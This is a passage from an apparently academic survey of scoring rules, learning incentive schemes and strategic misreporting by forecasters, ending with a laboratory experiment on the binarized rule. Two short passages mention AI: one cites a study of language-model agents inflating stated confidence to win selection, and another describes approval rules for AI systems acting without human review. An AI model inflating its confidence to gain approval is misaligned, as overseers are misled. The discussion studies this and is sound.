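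The usual measure of success is regret, the profit she would have made by using the best rule in all T rounds minus the profit she made. Chen and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than T<sup>2/3</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. The safety margin alone produces that rate, since losses proportional to t<sup>−1/3</sup> add up to a total proportional to T<sup>2/3</sup>. In the worst case, the searches reduce her profit by about as much again. Her average loss per round therefore shrinks as T<sup>−1/3</sup>, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states. Chen and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could achieve a better rate.

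A manager may care less about profits along the way than about ending up with a good rule. Chen and colleagues' method finds a rule within ε of the best profit after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. Wang, Li and Wang's *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025) reduces this to 1/ε², so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds instead of 1,000. The algorithm's safety margin for each level of effort depends on how often the manager has successfully induced that level, and the algorithm stops once her estimates for the level that currently looks best are precise enough. The paper also gives the first bound on the number of rounds that depends on the specific problem. Clearly inferior levels need few rounds, because the number required falls with the square of the profit gap. Even when the manager knows which level is best,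 she needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to find out how little she can pay for it.

All of this assumes that she can see the analyst's effort. Wang and colleagues suggest making it visible, for instance by requiring an expert to host his survey on the company's website. Chen and colleagues mention that she might instead infer the level of effort from the beliefs it produces, if different levels produce different beliefs. She would then depend even more on truthful reports.

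### Rules to start from

Both algorithms need a set of starting rules, one for each level of effort, under which the analyst prefers that level by a clear margin. The safety margin and the binary searches both use these rules. Chen and colleagues prove that without these starting rules, if there are at least three levels of effort and three possible beliefs, every algorithm has cases in which regret grows in proportion to T, so the manager may never learn the best payment rule.

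The proof constructs a case with three levels, only one of which is worth having. The manager knows everything about the best rule except one number. If she sets it too low, the analyst chooses one of the bad levels, and if she sets it too high, he chooses the other. He chooses the good level only at a single value, or in an interval as narrow as we like. From each failure she learns whether to raise or lower the number, so she can close in on the interval by binary search. But however many rounds she has played, the interval may be too narrow for her to have hit it, and she loses at least a fixed amount every round until she does.

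In easier cases she can find starting rules by experiment, for example by trying strongly proper rules at random. Under each rule, she slightly lowers the payment for each possible report to check that the analyst still chooses the same level of effort. This works if each level of effort is clearly the analyst's best choice under a reasonable share of the rules.

A quicker method is to pay him a share of her trading profit and vary the share. Suppose three levels of effort cost him 0, 1 and 2 and earn her 1, 5 and 7. He moves from the lowest level to the middle one when his share reaches a quarter, and to the highest when it reaches a half, so a binary search over shares finds all three. The search can find the middle level because the second unit of effort adds less profit than the first. If the levels earned her 1, 2 and 7, he would go straight from the lowest to the highest at a share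 of one third, and no share would induce the middle level.

### A cost inferred from the wrong beliefs

Now suppose the analyst believes 0.8 or 0.2 after doing the research, but from habit reports 0.7 or 0.3. Under the quadratic rule he expects 0.83 if he works and 0.75 if he doesn't, so working gains him 0.08 per unit of payment scale. The manager assumes his reports match his beliefs, so she calculates that he expects 0.79 if he works and gains only 0.04. If the research costs him 0.04, he starts working when the payment scale reaches one half. She multiplies her figure of 0.04 by one half and concludes that the research costs him 0.02, half the true amount.

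This does no harm as long as she only scales the quadratic rule up or down. To cover a cost of 0.02 with a gain of 0.04 per unit of scale, she needs a scale of one half, which is correct because the two errors cancel. They stop cancelling when she changes the shape of the rule, and the linear program is meant to find a better shape.

To follow what happens, we need a manager who would buy the stock on a report of 0.7, so let a fall cost her 2 instead of 3, which lowers her threshold to 2/3. (With the old threshold of 0.75, she would never buy on this analyst's reports. The algorithm would conclude that his research is useless to her and stop paying for it.)

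The cheapest way to buy this research is the V-shaped rule, which pays only for naming the correct side of one half. The manager calculates that the research is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 to him per unit under this rule, so she announces it at a scale of 0.1 to cover the cost, which she puts at 0.02. But he names the correct side 80% of the time, regardless of the probability he reports, so the research is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to him. This is less than his actual cost of 0.04, so he stops doing the research. To cover his cost, she should have used a scale of 0.04 / 0.3 ≈ 0.133.

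The safety margin protects her for a while. If her starting rule is the full quadratic one, the analyst keeps working until its weight in the blend falls below 0.2, which, ignoring estimation error, happens after about 1,000 rounds. She then runs the prescribed search and finds that he switches at a weight of 0.2, where by her figures the research is worth 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.024 to him. She now has an upper bound of 0.02 on the cost from her earlier search and a lower bound of 0.024 from this one. Apart from sampling error, the bounds couldn't conflict like this if the analyst reported his beliefs and chose his effort exactly.

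Chen and colleagues' algorithm doesn't check for such a contradiction. It takes the midpoint of the two bounds, 0.022, which still leads to an offer he refuses. More searching doesn't help, because her upper bound stays at 0.02 and her lower bound can't rise above 0.027. The midpoint therefore never reaches 0.027, the value she needs to pay him enough. He keeps refusing as the safety margin shrinks, and her losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. His fixed habit costs him only 0.01 per unit of payment under the quadratic rule, but because of it the theorem no longer covers her case.

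### What the outcomes reveal

She could have noticed the problem much earlier, because she sees what the stock does. If 0.7 were an accurate probability, about 280 of every 400 stocks he rated at 0.7 would rise. With this analyst about 320 will, and chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. She can then recalibrate by reading each 0.7 as 0.8, for as long as his habit lasts. She can infer the cost correctly even without recalibrating. At a scale of one half, she pays him 0.415 on average when he works and 0.375 when he doesn't, and the difference is the true cost of 0.04.

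Chen and colleagues' manager records the outcomes, but the algorithm doesn't use them to check reports. It calculates expected payments from the reports alone, as if the stock rose exactly 70% of the time after a report of 0.7. Wang and colleagues estimate beliefs from reports in the same way.

The algorithm for several agents in *Online Information Acquisition* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and Gatti, 2023) does use the outcomes. Each analyst reports which signal he saw rather than a probability. The algorithm works out what each signal means from how often each state followed it, and infers costs from the payments the principal made. An analyst who would shade his probabilities can't do so if he reports only "favourable" or "unfavourable", but this is a side effect of using outcomes to make up for the missing probabilities. Cacciamani and colleagues still assume that each analyst reports honestly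 when honesty is his best response.

Their algorithm also achieves T<sup>2/3</sup>. The best scheme for several analysts can require each one's payment to depend on what the others report, but this is risky while the principal is still learning. If the scheme fails to make honesty an equilibrium, each analyst's best report depends on how the others are misreporting, and Cacciamani and colleagues regard the result as unpredictable. Their algorithm therefore pays each analyst only for his own report while the principal is learning the analysts' costs, and links the payments once the principal knows enough to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium.

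However, she can't learn what an analyst believes from outcomes. A second analyst might honestly report 0.7 because he underrates a signal that is right 80% of the time, and his research might cost him only 0.02. He thinks the research is worth 0.04 per unit under the quadratic rule, so he too starts working at a scale of one half. His reports, outcomes and switching point are the same as those of the analyst who shades. Under the V-shaped rule, he starts working at a scale of 0.1, while the analyst who shades starts at 0.133.

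| | Shades a belief of 0.8 (true cost 0.04) | Honestly believes 0.7 (true cost 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts working under the quadratic rule at a scale of | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Starts working under the V-shaped rule at a scale of | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| Cost calculated from reports (quadratic, V-shaped) | 0.02, 0.027 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Cost calculated from actual payments (quadratic, V-shaped) | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 |

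If the analyst shades his reports, the manager should calculate the cost from what she actually pays. If he underrates his signal, she should calculate it from his reports, because he decides whether to work based on what he mistakenly expects to earn. She should recalibrate both analysts' reports before buying stocks. She can't tell which analyst she has from one payment rule, so she needs two rules of different shapes. Only the right method gives the same cost under both. The question of which method to use doesn't arise for Chen and colleagues' "almighty" agent.

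### An analyst who looks ahead

An analyst who knows that his reports will shape next year's rule may distort them on purpose rather than out of habit. For example, an analyst with the same signal and a cost of 0.04 might report 0.9 whenever he believes 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, this costs him 0.01 per unit, so he gains 0.08 per unit from working and starts working at a scale of one half, like the analyst who shades. But the manager calculates a gain of 0.16 per unit from his reports and infers a cost of 0.08, twice the true cost.

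When she moves to the V-shaped rule, she thinks the research is worth 0.4 per unit to him, so she sets the scale at 0.2 to cover its cost of 0.08. A scale of 0.133 would have been enough to get him to do the research. After paying for it, he nets 0.12 per round on average instead of 0.067. The lie cost him 0.005 per round while she was learning at half scale, but it costs him nothing under the V-shaped rule, which pays the same for reports of 0.8 and 0.9.

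Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the analyst considers each round separately. A manager who checks outcomes has some protection, since stocks the analyst rates at 0.9 will rise only 80% of the time. If she infers the cost from her actual payments, she estimates it at 0.04 and the lie gains him nothing. He can still raise his pay by refusing work he would gladly do, as in the earlier example of the patient analyst, and she can't detect this from outcomes because he has made no false report. She could avoid both problems by learning the rule from one group of analysts and using it on another, if she can find two groups that are similar enough.

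A proper rule makes honesty the best policy for each payment taken alone, but not necessarily for a series of payments. *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions* (Ban, 2017) studies this problem when experts take turns forecasting the same event. Each expert is paid for how much he improves the public forecast, as measured by the logarithmic rule, a strictly proper rule that pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. An expert's last forecast will be honest, but an earlier one may not be, because he can profit by misleading the next expert and then correcting him.

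In one of Ban's examples, two experts estimate a number. The second expert's error is equally likely to be almost the same as the first's or almost exactly the opposite. If their estimates differ, the second expert concludes that the errors are opposite and confidently announces the midpoint. The first expert can exploit this by shifting his announced estimate, so that the two estimates differ even when the errors are the same. The second expert then confidently announces a wrong number, and the first collects a large reward for correcting it. The first expert loses a fixed amount by shifting his estimate, but his reward grows without limit as the second expert's confidence grows.

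Ban proves that the temptation disappears under the logarithmic rule if all the experts' signals follow a joint normal distribution and everyone knows how precise each signal is. Experts then do best by being honest in every forecast, regardless of the number or order of forecasts. The result covers what one forecaster can gain by misleading others, but not the manager's problem, where the analyst gains by changing the rule itself.

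### An analyst who is learning too

An analyst may also fall short of a best response because he is still learning what pays. Small mistakes about effort are tolerable. If he always comes within δ of his best payoff, he chooses wrongly only when the two options are within δ of each other, and the inferred cost is off by at most δ. Larger mistakes are a problem because each step of a binary search depends on a single response. Suppose he would normally work at any scale from 0.3 upwards but refuses once at 0.5. The search then discards everything below 0.5, he works at every higher scale she tries, and the search settles on 0.5. An analyst who is still learning is especially likely to make such a mistake, since each step uses a rule he has never seen.

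Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a broad class of games between a principal and an agent who learns from experience. They assume only that the agent's learning method works tolerably well in the long run, and they consider two standards for this. In each round, the agent receives a message from the principal and chooses an action. He has *no regret* if, in hindsight, no fixed way of responding to the messages would have earned him noticeably more per round. He has *no swap regret* if he also couldn't have earned noticeably more per round by switching to a different action in all the rounds where he took a particular action after a particular message. The second standard is stricter because an agent can do well overall while one of his actions regularly turns out badly.

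Let U* be the most the principal can earn per round from an agent who best-responds, and let δ be the learning agent's average regret per round. Lin and Chen prove that she can secure at least

U* − O(√δ)

from an agent with no regret, where O(√δ) stands for at most a constant times √δ. She can do so with one fixed strategy and without knowing how he learns. If he has no swap regret, and δ is his average swap regret, she can't earn more than

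U* + O(δ),

even if she knows his learning method and changes her strategy to exploit it. Against an agent who meets only the weaker standard, she can sometimes earn much more than U*.

The square root appears because an agent can lose δ on average by making mistakes that each lose him √δ in a fraction √δ of the rounds. If δ = 0.01, he loses 0.1 in one round out of ten, and in each of those rounds the principal may lose everything she had to gain. Lin and Chen give a case in which she can't avoid a loss of order √δ. With standard learning methods, average regret shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, so the bound on her shortfall shrinks only as T<sup>−1/4</sup>, and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

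These bounds assume that the agent has no private information, so they do not cover the analyst, whose signal and costs are both private. Lin and Chen point out that the upper bound fails for agents with private information. Earlier work on auctions and related games found that a principal can sometimes earn far more than U* from such an agent, even if he has no swap regret. The lower bound also assumes that the principal keeps one strategy throughout. An agent with no regret plays close to a best response when the principal's strategy is fixed, but not necessarily when it keeps changing, and a manager who is learning her own payment rule changes it almost every round.

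## When a false report is the agent's best response

An analyst who always chooses his best response will still misreport if he wants something other than the highest expected payment. He may dislike risk, or he may gain from what the manager does with his report. Theorists have proposed remedies for both problems, but they require the manager to know more about the analyst or give something up.

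### Risk aversion

Suppose a payment of x is worth u(x) to the analyst, and each extra unit of money is worth less to him than the one before. Under the quadratic rule, a report of r pays him a = 1 − (1 − r)² if the stock rises and b = 1 − r² if it falls. He maximises q·u(a) + (1 − q)·u(b), and setting the derivative to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × u′(a)/u′(b).

If u is linear, the last factor is 1 and he reports his belief. If he reports more than one half, he gets more money after a rise than after a fall. If he is also risk averse, an extra unit of money is worth less to him after a rise, so the last factor is below 1 and he reports a number closer to one half than his belief. With u(x) = √x and a belief of 0.8, his best report is about 0.74. This is just under the manager's threshold of 0.75, so she passes up a stock she should buy.

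A cautious enough analyst prefers the certain payment from reporting 0.5 to the gamble of reporting honestly, as in Liu and Saona's example, but he prefers some report between 0.5 and his belief to either. At 0.5 he is paid the same whatever the outcome, so moving his report slightly towards his belief raises his average payment at almost no risk. His best report rises steadily with his belief, so a manager who knows u can use the formula to work out his belief from his report.

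Paying the agent more moves his report further from his belief. Suppose his utility u is the square root of his total wealth and he already has 10 units. Under the quadratic rule, he reports 0.796 when he believes 0.8. The gap is small because the payment is small relative to his wealth. If the manager multiplies every payment by ten, the agent reports 0.77.

If she knows how risk averse he is, she can change the payments instead of decoding the reports. Liu and Saona assume exponential utility, u(x) = −e<sup>−θx</sup>, where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. They prove that the usual theory of proper rules carries over once e<sup>−θs</sup> replaces each payment s. The analyst wants the average of these transformed payments to be as low as possible, so the curve of honest payoffs is now concave and its supporting lines touch it from above. To build such a rule, the manager can take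 any score h between 0 and 1 that is proper for a risk-neutral agent, and pay

s = −(1/θ) log(1 − (1 − e<sup>−θ</sup>)h).

His utility from s is a linear function of h, so the report that maximises his expected h also maximises his expected utility.

For example, let θ = log 2. This analyst would accept a certain 0.415 instead of an even chance of 0 or 1, and under the plain quadratic rule he too reports about 0.74 when his belief is 0.8. The formula becomes s = −log₂(1 − h/2), and the payments change as follows.

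| | Quadratic rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.8, stock rises | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Reports 0.8, stock falls | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Reports 0.5, either way | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The safe option has lost enough value that he now reports 0.8. The research is also worth more to him, 0.108 instead of 0.073.

Liu and Saona also find the rule that gives this agent the strongest incentive to do the research. The rule depends only on the prior and θ, and its kink is at the prior, as in the risk-neutral case. When the prior is one half, it is the same V-shaped rule as before. Some risk aversion makes the research more attractive under this rule, because the research turns a coin toss into a safer bet. In the running example, the research is worth 0.30 to a risk-neutral analyst and 0.32 to one with θ = log 2. As θ grows without limit, the value of the research falls to zero, because an extremely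 cautious analyst considers only the case where he is wrong and gets nothing.

With a prior of 0.8, the manager can add 0.75 to every payment that Li and colleagues' rule specifies after a rise without changing a risk-neutral analyst's choices. A risk-averse analyst values the addition as insurance, and Liu and Saona prove that correcting the rule without it would give him a weaker incentive. For θ = log 2, their best rule pays 1 after a rise and 0 after a fall if the report is above 0.8. If the report is below 0.8, it pays 0.68 after a rise and 1 after a fall.

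All of this requires the manager to know θ. If she wants one rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion, Liu and Saona prove that she can learn very little. An extremely cautious analyst looks only at the worst payment each report could bring, so all reports short of certainty must share the same worst payment. The rule can then offer at most two different pairs of payments, and analysts with every degree of caution must switch between them at exactly one half. She can do little except pay a fixed larger sum if the outcome he calls more likely occurs, or pay without regard to his report. She learns whether he thinks a rise is more likely than not, but not whether his belief exceeds 0.75. If the prior is 0.8 and research would move him to 0.7 or 0.9, he names a rise either way and has no reason to do the research.

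### Paying in chances of a prize

That result applies when the agent is paid a fixed sum of money in each state. It doesn't cover the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), the agent wins the prize if his prediction error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing. In the quadratic version, the manager draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if (ω − r)² is below it. The chance of winning is then 1 − (ω − r)², the same as the earlier quadratic score.

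Only two payments are possible, so the agent's expected utility is the utility of the smaller one plus the probability of receiving the larger one times a fixed positive amount. He therefore makes the report that maximizes this probability, whatever the shape of u. Sandroni and Shmaya state the general principle, which is to pay one of two sums and use any proper score to set the probability of the larger one.

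Liu and Saona point out that the corrected rule from the previous section pays the analyst the sums he would accept for certain in place of these lottery tickets. When he does the research, the lottery costs the manager 0.84 on average and the corrected rule costs her 0.81. The lottery costs 0.03 more, but she can use it without knowing how cautious he is.

She still can't tell how much research the lottery will lead the analyst to do. Research raises his chance of winning the prize from 75% to 84%, and how much money that increase is worth to him depends on u. The lottery also works as intended only if he combines the stock's movement and the random draw into a single chance of winning, and people in experiments have not always responded to lottery payments as the theory predicts.

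### Correcting each person's reports

Another approach keeps the quadratic rule and corrects the reports afterwards. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, proposed a correction for distortions due to risk attitudes and to probability weighting, the tendency to treat a probability as larger or smaller than it is. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, extended the idea to modern theories of choice that drop expected utility. The experimenter first has each person report on events with known probabilities, such as draws from a bag whose contents they can see. This gives a map from true probabilities to that person's reports. The experimenter then inverts the map to correct the person's report on the event of interest, without having to specify u.

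Probability weighting can make it impossible to infer the analyst's belief from his report. Suppose he doesn't mind risk as such but gives the better-paid outcome a weight of p² when its probability is p. If he believes a rise has probability 0.8, he gives it a weight of 0.64 and reports 0.64. If his belief is anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.71, neither outcome would get a weight above one half even as the better-paid one, so he reports 0.5 and the manager can't recover his belief. A later method by Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, which Liu and Saona cite, avoids this by adding a fixed sum to the payments for one of the outcomes. If the manager adds 1 to every payment after a rise, a rise is always the better-paid outcome. The analyst then always reports the square of his belief, and she can recover it by taking the square root.

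She needs a map for each analyst for this method, with enough points to correct any report he might make. She also has to assume that he treats a stock, whose true probability nobody knows, the same way he treats draws from a bag.

### A benefit for crossing a threshold

Now let the analyst be neutral towards risk but gain something from the decision. An earlier example gave him 0.2r for talking up the stock, which moved his best report by 0.1 at every belief where there was room. A benefit that depends on a yes-or-no decision works differently. Suppose he receives b if the manager buys, she buys at reports of 0.75 or more, and she pays him w times the quadratic score. If his belief is d below 0.75, reporting 0.75 gains him b and loses him wd². The score deters him only if

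b ≤ wd².

The analyst gets the whole benefit as soon as his report reaches the threshold, while the penalty for a small lie is close to zero. With w = 1 and b = 0.01, every analyst who believes between 0.65 and 0.75 reports 0.75. The manager must set w to 100 to shrink that interval to a width of 0.01, and no finite weight removes it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language-model agents that compete for a limited number of places by stating their confidence, and also reports such inflation in experiments.

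The earlier rule has a kink at 0.75. If an analyst's belief is a distance d from that threshold, a lie that crosses it costs the analyst 4d/3 instead of d². A benefit of 0.01 therefore makes lying worthwhile only for analysts whose beliefs are within 0.0075 of the threshold.

### Compensating for the stake

Boutilier removes the temptation to lie by adjusting the forecaster's pay to offset his stake in the decision. In his example of the mayor's ceremony in the park, the forecaster may get a small kickback if she rents a banquet hall instead. The mayor can pay him according to a proper scoring rule and subtract the kickback whenever she chooses the hall. His total gain is then the score alone, so he does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that a compensation scheme makes honesty optimal only if the payment and the stake together form a proper scoring rule.

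One of Boutilier's schemes pays the expert whatever he loses when the mayor doesn't take the decision he prefers. In the kickback example, she would pay the forecaster the value of the kickback whenever she uses the park. He then gets the same sum whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie but also no reason to be careful, and she has to add a strictly proper score. Boutilier also works out which schemes leave the expert willing to take part.

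The mayor has to know the size of the kickback, and even small mistakes about it matter. Suppose an analyst earns a commission of 0.10 if the manager buys a stock. If she subtracts 0.09 from his pay when she buys, the remaining 0.01 gives every analyst whose belief is between 0.65 and 0.75 a reason to overstate it, as before. If she subtracts 0.11, a purchase costs him 0.01. An analyst whose belief is 0.8 then reports just under 0.75, which lowers his score by only about 0.0025, and the manager doesn't buy a stock she would have bought on a truthful report.

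Zhou and colleagues add a charge that makes such lies more expensive. Suppose two agents compete for one place, and their proposals will succeed with probabilities 0.70 and 0.75. If the weaker agent reports 0.76, it takes the place and receives credit for its own result, worth 0.70 on average, but is charged 0.75, the value its rival reported. Displacing the better proposal therefore costs it 0.05, while the quadratic score alone would deduct 0.0036. The coordinator still has to know how much an agent benefits from selection itself and subtract that amount. It must also give every proposal, including those it rejects, some chance of being audited to find out whether the proposal would have succeeded.

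### Allowing for the lie

Sometimes the manager can't compensate the analyst for his stake, because someone else sets his score or she has no way to pay him. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a principal who controls only how the chance of approval depends on the report, such as an overseer who decides whether an AI system may act without human review. They prove that whenever the principal can approve exactly the right cases, the best approval rule gives some agents a reason to misreport.

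An approval rule that inflated every report equally would lead the principal to choose badly. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 to the agent and its probability equals his report. Under the quadratic score, every agent then reports 0.02 above his belief, which the principal could subtract. But she would also approve an action with a 20% chance of success 22% of the time. To approve every action above her break-even point and none below it, she needs the probability of approval to rise sharply at a cutoff, which makes some agents inflate their reports more than others.

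The manager can solve this by raising the report she requires before she buys. An analyst who believes exactly 0.75 will sacrifice up to 0.04 of his score to get her to buy, so he will inflate his report by at most 0.2. She therefore buys only at reports of 0.95 or more. An analyst who believes 0.8 raises his report to 0.95, which lowers his score by 0.0225, and she buys. An analyst who believes 0.7 would lose 0.0625 by doing the same, so he reports honestly and she doesn't buy. Lovén and Tarkoma call the new threshold the reserve and prove that it sorts the cases perfectly under every strictly proper score, provided the prize is not too large. The manager doesn't need to know how common each belief is.

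She doesn't need a sudden cut-off either. In this example, her probability of buying can rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at 0.95. This is the smallest slope that sorts perfectly, but a slightly smaller one does little harm because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

If the prize exceeds 0.0625, an analyst just below the threshold gains even by reporting 1, so no reserve can deter them. With a prize of 0.1, the investor can instead buy with probability 0.625 after a report of 1 and never after any other report. This deters every analyst whose belief is below 0.75, but the investor misses three in eight of the stocks she should buy.

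The manager must know what a purchase is worth to the analyst relative to his score. Suppose she sets the bar at 0.95 because she thinks the prize is 0.04, but it is really 0.05. Analysts whose belief is as low as 0.726 will then report 0.95 and secure the purchase. Under compensation, the same mistake of 0.01 let analysts with beliefs as low as 0.65 secure it, so the reserve is less sensitive to the mistake in this example. But the reserve gives her worse information. Even if the prize is 0.04, everyone whose belief is between 0.75 and 0.95 reports 0.95. This is harmless if she only has to decide whether to buy, but it misleads a colleague who takes the figure as a probability.

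### When only the chosen option gets tested

So far the manager has seen what the stock does whether or not she buys it. But if she funds one of two projects, she sees only how that one turns out. Suppose the analyst believes project A will succeed with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.1. The manager funds the project he rates higher and pays him the quadratic score on his forecast for it. If he is honest, she funds A and his expected payment is 0.76. If he says that A has no chance and reports B honestly, she funds B and never sees how A would have turned out, so his lie is not tested. His expected payment is then 0.91, because B's likely failure is easier to predict than A's outcome.

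According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem when the principal always takes the option that looks best. Chen and Kash then generalised the model to ask which scores are proper for a given way of turning reports into choices. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes this setting. Honesty about every option is strictly best only if the principal gives each option some chance of being chosen.

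She can then divide each project's score by her probability of funding it, as in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). If she funds the better-looking project 95% of the time, she divides its score by 0.95 and the other project's score by 0.05. On average, this cancels out the funding probabilities, so the analyst expects 0.76 + 0.91 whichever project looks better and gains nothing by steering her. But she must fund the worse project one time in twenty, even though she already knows it is worse. Payments can also reach 20. To cap them at 1, she must divide them all by 20, which shrinks the reward for doing the research by the same factor.

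If she needs only a good choice and an honest figure for the option she takes, she can pay him more when that option does well. Let the analyst recommend a project and give its chance of success as r, and pay him

(1 − r²)/2 + rω,

where ω is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is like giving him half a unit and letting him buy r shares in the project at a total cost of r²/2. If the true chance is q, his best r is q and he expects (1 + q²)/2, so he gets 0.68 from recommending A and 0.505 from recommending B. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) study payments of this type as decision scoring rules. His reward must rise with her own gain, so she has to be able to measure that gain afterwards. If the state will become public whatever she does, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives a simpler method, which scores the recommended action by what it would have been worth to her, even if she ignored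 the advice.

Hudson instead has two analysts compete, with the manager paying each his own score minus the other's. Suppose they share the same beliefs about the projects. The manager gives each project the better of its two forecasts and funds the one that then looks best. If one analyst says that A has no chance while the other truthfully reports 0.6, she funds A. The liar expects a score of 0.4 against his rival's 0.76, so he expects to lose 0.36. Neither analyst can gain by steering her towards a predictable failure, since that would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that the manager takes the best option in every equilibrium, but this requires at least two analysts who don't collude.

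### Paying for a decision and a belief together

A risk-averse analyst can also use his report as insurance. Suppose the analyst with θ = log 2 owns shares that will gain him 0.5 if the stock rises. He can't influence the price, but a lower report brings him more money after a fall, when he needs it more. If he believes the probability of a rise is 0.8, he now reports 0.69 under the quadratic rule, instead of the 0.74 he would report without the shares. The binarized rule doesn't make him truthful either, because the prize is worth less to him after a rise, when he is already richer. Under that rule he reports 0.74 instead of 0.8.

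*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites a 2010 finding by Blanco and colleagues that some experimental subjects hedge like this when the experimenter pays them for both a choice and a stated belief. The experimenter can prevent it by choosing at random which of the two to pay for, so that the subject never receives both payments. The manager can do the same with a bonus she pays him, but she can't cancel the gain on shares he owns privately.

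Random payment doesn't help when the question concerns the subject's own choice. In an example from Pęski and Stewart, someone answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that his answer is right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the stated probability earns twice the quadratic score. If his best answer has a 40% chance of being right and he reports that truthfully, he expects 0.4 + 2 × 0.76 = 1.92. If he picks an answer he knows is wrong and reports a probability of zero, he gets 2. In an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, subjects earned a bonus for guessing their own rank in an arithmetic contest, so someone with little hope of winning might have gained by doing badly on purpose and guessing last place.

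Pęski and Stewart call a question *incentivizable* if some payment makes the true answer uniquely best without changing which choices are best in the original task. They prove that such a payment exists in any task if the question asks for the expected payoff of the choice made, or for that payoff plus something the choice doesn't affect. The payment for the belief can then rise with the payoff of the choice. The formula used for the two projects does this for the multiple-choice question. It pays (1 + q²)/2 on average for an honest statement, so picking a worse answer lowers both payments.

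The question the manager asks can change the analyst's decision. Suppose the analyst makes the purchase himself, gaining 0.1 if the stock rises and losing 0.3 if it falls, so he should buy only if he believes the chance of a rise is above 0.75. The manager then asks how likely his decision is to prove right and pays him by the same formula. If he believes the chance of a rise is 0.7, he can state 0.7 if he buys but only 0.3 if he doesn't, and the higher figure pays better. As a result, he buys whenever his belief is above about 0.57. Because there are only two possible choices, the manager could correct this by adjusting the payments for each one. She could also ask how much he expects to earn from his decision, which needs no such adjustment if she pays by a scheme that rises with the answer.

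For some questions, no payment makes an honest answer the agent's best response. If a student is paid for each correct answer on a multiple-choice test, the examiner can reward him for honestly reporting how much he expects to improve between two parts of the test, but not for honestly reporting the chance that his total exceeds some mark. To tell which questions can be rewarded this way, the examiner must know what the student earns from every possible answer. The examiner can instead ask for the student's whole belief about which answers are correct and pay at random for either the test or the belief. This works for any question, but the student has to report a probability for every possible combination of correct answers.

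## Laboratory tests with people whose true beliefs are known

The binarized rule should lead anyone who wants the best chance of the prize to report honestly, however cautious he is. To test whether people do, an experimenter has to know what they believe, because a report is false only if it differs from the person's belief. Comparing reports with outcomes isn't enough, since an analyst who shades his reports can have the same record as one who honestly underrates his signal. Experimenters therefore usually tell participants the probability. Someone who knows that a fair coin will determine the outcome should believe 0.5, so if he reports 0.7, there is good reason to call his report false.

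### Testing reports when the belief is unknown

Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows how much an experimenter can learn without knowing the belief. His method is for people who care about the event itself, and it takes one extra choice. Suppose a Democrat puts her candidate's chance of winning at 0.5, but would enjoy a cash prize half as much again if the candidate won. Under the binarized rule she does best to report odds of 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. The experimenter then offers her two coin tosses:

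- Heads brings her the prize and her candidate's campaign a donation. Tails brings neither.
- Heads brings her the prize. Tails brings the campaign the donation.

Either way she has an even chance of the prize and the campaign has an even chance of the donation, so her choice can't help the candidate and only determines whether the two payments come together. The donation makes a win a little more likely, and she enjoys the prize more after a win, so she prefers to have the payments together. Tsakas proves that people who overstated the probability prefer the toss that combines the payments, people who understated it prefer the toss that separates them, and people who reported truthfully are indifferent. The experimenter learns the direction of the misreport but not its size.

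The proof assumes that her report was the best one for her, given what she wants. The method can therefore detect a false report that is a best response, but not a failure to best-respond. Someone with no stake in the election who reports 0.6 by mistake is indifferent between the tosses, so she passes as truthful. The choice also matters very little to the Democrat. If the donation raises her candidate's chance by one percentage point, choosing the right toss gains her a quarter of one percent of what the prize is worth to her after a defeat. To test whether people best-respond, experimenters need a probability they already know.

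### The Pittsburgh experiment

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on undergraduates in a Pittsburgh laboratory. Experimental economists already preferred this rule, and most of them used it to measure beliefs they could not check.

In each of ten rounds, either a red urn or a blue urn was selected at random. The screen showed participants the chance of the red urn being selected, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. They then clicked on a slider from 0 to 100% to report how likely it was that the red urn had been selected. The correct answer at this point was the chance already shown on the screen. Next they saw one ball from the selected urn, and then another, and updated their answer each time.

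The prize was $8, and the chances of winning it matched the quadratic scores in the running example. A participant who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 and reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, or 84% overall. If he reports 0.7, those chances are 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. If he reports 0.5, he has a 75% chance either way.

Sixty participants had full details of these payoffs. The instructions told them that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, and described in words how the lottery worked. As they moved the slider, the screen showed their chance of winning with each urn. After each round they saw which urn had been used and the chance of winning their reports had given them.

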